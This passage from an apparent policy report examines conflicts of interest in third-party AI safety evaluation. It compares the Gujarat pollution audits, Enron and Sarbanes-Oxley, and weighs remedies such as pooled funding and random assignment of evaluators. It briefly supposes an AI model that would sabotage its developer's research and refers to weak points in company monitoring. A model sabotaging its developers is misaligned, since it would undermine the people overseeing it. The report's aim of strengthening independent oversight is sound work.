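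- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of each auditor's measurements soon after the visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if the repeat checks showed that their reports were accurate.

Under the old rules, the audits were very unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but according to independent measurements, 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

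Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Those who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore came from the rules and not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules, enough to make an average plant cleaner than about 58% of those plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closure, for extreme violations. In 2015 the regulator began assigning auditors at random throughout the state.

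The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, repeat checks and bonuses. A government that copied only central payment might achieve much less.

Pollution is also easier to check than the safety of an AI model. An engineer can measure the same chimney again a few weeks later and compare the reading with a legal limit, but two competent evaluators could study the same model and honestly disagree about whether it would sabotage its developer's research. The Gujarat system would work best for claims a second evaluator could verify from records, such as whether testing began before staff used a model, or how many safety alerts went unanswered for more than a day.

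Gujarat's experience is also a warning about laws that require audits. Audits there were already compulsory and there was a market of approved auditors, but plants could choose the ones who told them what they wanted to hear. The FRONTIER Act, the House proposal that would make developers accept embedded evaluators, would create a market for independent verification, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026), which expects it to attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers, and so move expertise out of the AI companies. If companies can still choose their auditors, having more auditors could even make the problem worse, because companies would be more likely to find a lenient one.

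### Advising and auditing the same client

A firm that both advises and audits a company has two further reasons to be lenient. It may have to judge its own work, and it could lose the more profitable advisory contract if its audit is harsh.

The best-known example is Enron, an American energy company that hid large debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. These fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron mattered far more to the Houston partners who handled its account. Accenture's size may not make it independent of Anthropic either, since the staff who work with Anthropic may depend on that relationship.

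The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 stopped accountants from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. They cannot keep an audit client's books, design its financial software or run its internal audits. They can still give it tax advice if the directors on its audit committee approve, and they can sell consulting to companies they do not audit. The act also gave the audit committee, rather than executives, the job of choosing and paying the auditor.

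The evidence that this separation improves audits is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) studied American companies in financial trouble and found that auditors who earned more from other services were no less likely to warn that a client might fail. Fear of lawsuits and reputational damage may have kept them honest. AI evaluators have less to fear from lawsuits, because no law yet makes many people rely on their opinions the way shareholders rely on audited accounts.

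Banning AI evaluators from giving any advice would be excessive. When METR told Anthropic to survey more staff and word the questions neutrally, it was explaining what better evidence would look like, as accountants do during an audit. The conflict of interest becomes serious when an evaluator designs or builds a safeguard it will later judge. For example, Goodfire can reasonably help OpenAI improve its training, but someone else should then assess whether the improvements worked.

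Such a rule would require more experts, who are scarce, because each developer would need separate advisers and evaluators. Applying the rule to each client separately, as Sarbanes-Oxley does, could limit the number needed. One organisation could advise OpenAI and evaluate Anthropic while another did the reverse. Each would then know the secrets of two competitors, so both would need strict confidentiality rules.

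Advisers who don't do evaluations can take a developer's money with much less risk. If their work is poor, the company gets a test that doesn't run or a monitoring system its engineers can't maintain, and it has good reason to complain. However, a company that only wants to look careful may be happy with bad advice, so outsiders shouldn't treat hiring an adviser as evidence of safety.

### The dispute over close ties

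Even an evaluator that takes no payment may hesitate to criticise friends, former colleagues or a possible future employer. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountancy firm with comparable ties would probably have to refuse the work. He also notes that Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

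Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives share the concern. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That answers the concern about the investigation, but METR now has new work at OpenAI, and the concern would apply there too unless the investigator stays out of it.

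*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a pattern across the field in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR and was a founding adviser to Transluce. He also co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), whose certification standard for AI agents competes for some of the same attention. Many of the evaluators' staff and funders belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded AI safety. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if investors in oil companies funded the groups that checked those companies.

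The comparison is fair about how the funding looks, but it leaves out a difference in motive. Many donors to AI safety give because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, so their views may push evaluators towards alarm as well as leniency. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated could distrust METR for being too alarmist, the opposite of Gyges's concern. METR's record also doesn't suggest simple leniency, since it publicly criticised Anthropic's survey and reported that the company might have crossed its own warning threshold.

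AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating their models. They are right that a rule against all past ties would exclude many of the best candidates. In the autumn of 2026, it would have excluded the Anthropic employee who had just left to join METR, and who presumably knows where Anthropic's monitoring is weakest. Readers should still take these ties into account, even though the shortage of candidates explains why evaluators have them.

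METR's policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, sensibly requires staff to write down each possible conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would trust the assessment materially less. The weakness is that METR applies this test to itself. An outside body could apply it instead and decide who has to withdraw from a project. Gyges, for example, urges METR to let an accountancy firm review its conflicts publicly.

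Evaluators placed in a company's offices can form new ties with its staff. Chiodo imagines them going to staff drinks on Fridays and making friends they then find difficult to criticise. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted by Krywko, calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Experience with examiners stationed in banks supports the worry. But Chiodo insists that auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents can be as useless as none. Evaluators therefore have to talk to staff often without becoming too attached to them, and rules about money can do little to help.

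Evaluators and developers have started to write rules on conflicts of interest. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes Apollo's policy and calls for evaluation to be modelled on established industries. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes provisions on disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods, which generally make people wait before moving between an evaluator and the company it assesses.

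### Who counts as independent under the White House Accord

The accord's signatories promised to use independent outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to do this work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might invite a nonprofit to examine its training records for months, while the other might pay a consultancy to confirm that a list of policies exists.

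Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain customers if the signatories adopted her recommendations, but the gap she complains about would matter whoever pointed it out. She also warns that a firm may judge controls it helped design, and that customers may mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for approval of a whole system.

Her proposed remedies deserve more scepticism. She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent reviews of assessors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation. She also praises a new service, from AIUC and a professional body for accountants, that combines an established type of security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. These measures would help exclude incompetent assessors, but most would still let developers choose and pay their own. Accreditation could also favour large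 assurance firms that are used to paperwork over small research groups that know more about how models misbehave.

### Four ways to reduce the conflict

| Remedy | How it helps | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | No developer pays its own evaluator | Developers may still choose the evaluator and control its access |
| Assignment by a third party | A developer cannot pick a lenient evaluator | Few evaluators may have the right expertise and no conflicts |
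| Accreditation | Excludes unqualified sellers | The developer still chooses and pays |
| A public body | Can combine public funding with a legal right to enter | Political pressure, lower pay and capture |

**Pooled funding** would be cheap for frontier developers. At $400,000 per person, a team of six would cost each company $2.4 million a year, less than 0.5% of revenue even for a developer that takes in $500 million. American accountancy already has a similar system, in which listed companies pay a levy to fund the public board that inspects audit firms. The fund would need to commit money for several years, so that developers could not withdraw it after an unwelcome report. The AI Evaluator Forum similarly asks in its letter for funding that evaluators can count on even if their conclusions are unflattering.

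**Assignment by a third party** is harder with so few evaluators. A lottery might send specialists in biological risk to study a monitoring system. It would be more practical for a regulator or independent board to list the evaluators qualified for each question, remove those with serious conflicts, and choose at random from the rest. Even if only one remained, the regulator or board would have made the choice rather than the developer. Developers would object to admitting people they had not chosen, so the regulator or board would have to vet evaluators' security in advance.

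**Accreditation** is the easiest remedy to introduce and, on its own, probably the least effective. It would be more useful if the accrediting body also had a second evaluator recheck some of the work, and withdrew accreditation from evaluators whose reports were misleading.

A public body would not need developers' money or goodwill if a law gave it a budget and a right of entry. It might struggle to hire, since AI companies pay far more than governments do. A government that wanted its country's AI companies to succeed could also pressure its inspectors.

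Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Nuclear companies do something similar through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but they barely compete. Curi reports that some people think Musk's idea is unlikely to happen because AI developers compete so fiercely. A rival might also be too harsh a reviewer, since it would benefit from delaying a competitor's release.

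Combining these remedies would come closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. New York's new AI office, for example, will charge large developers for its running costs. If legislators gave it the power, it could use a similar levy to pay outside evaluators, assign them to companies and have other evaluators repeat some of their checks. The evaluators could still come from METR, Apollo Research or Accenture, but a developer could not replace them because it disliked their report.
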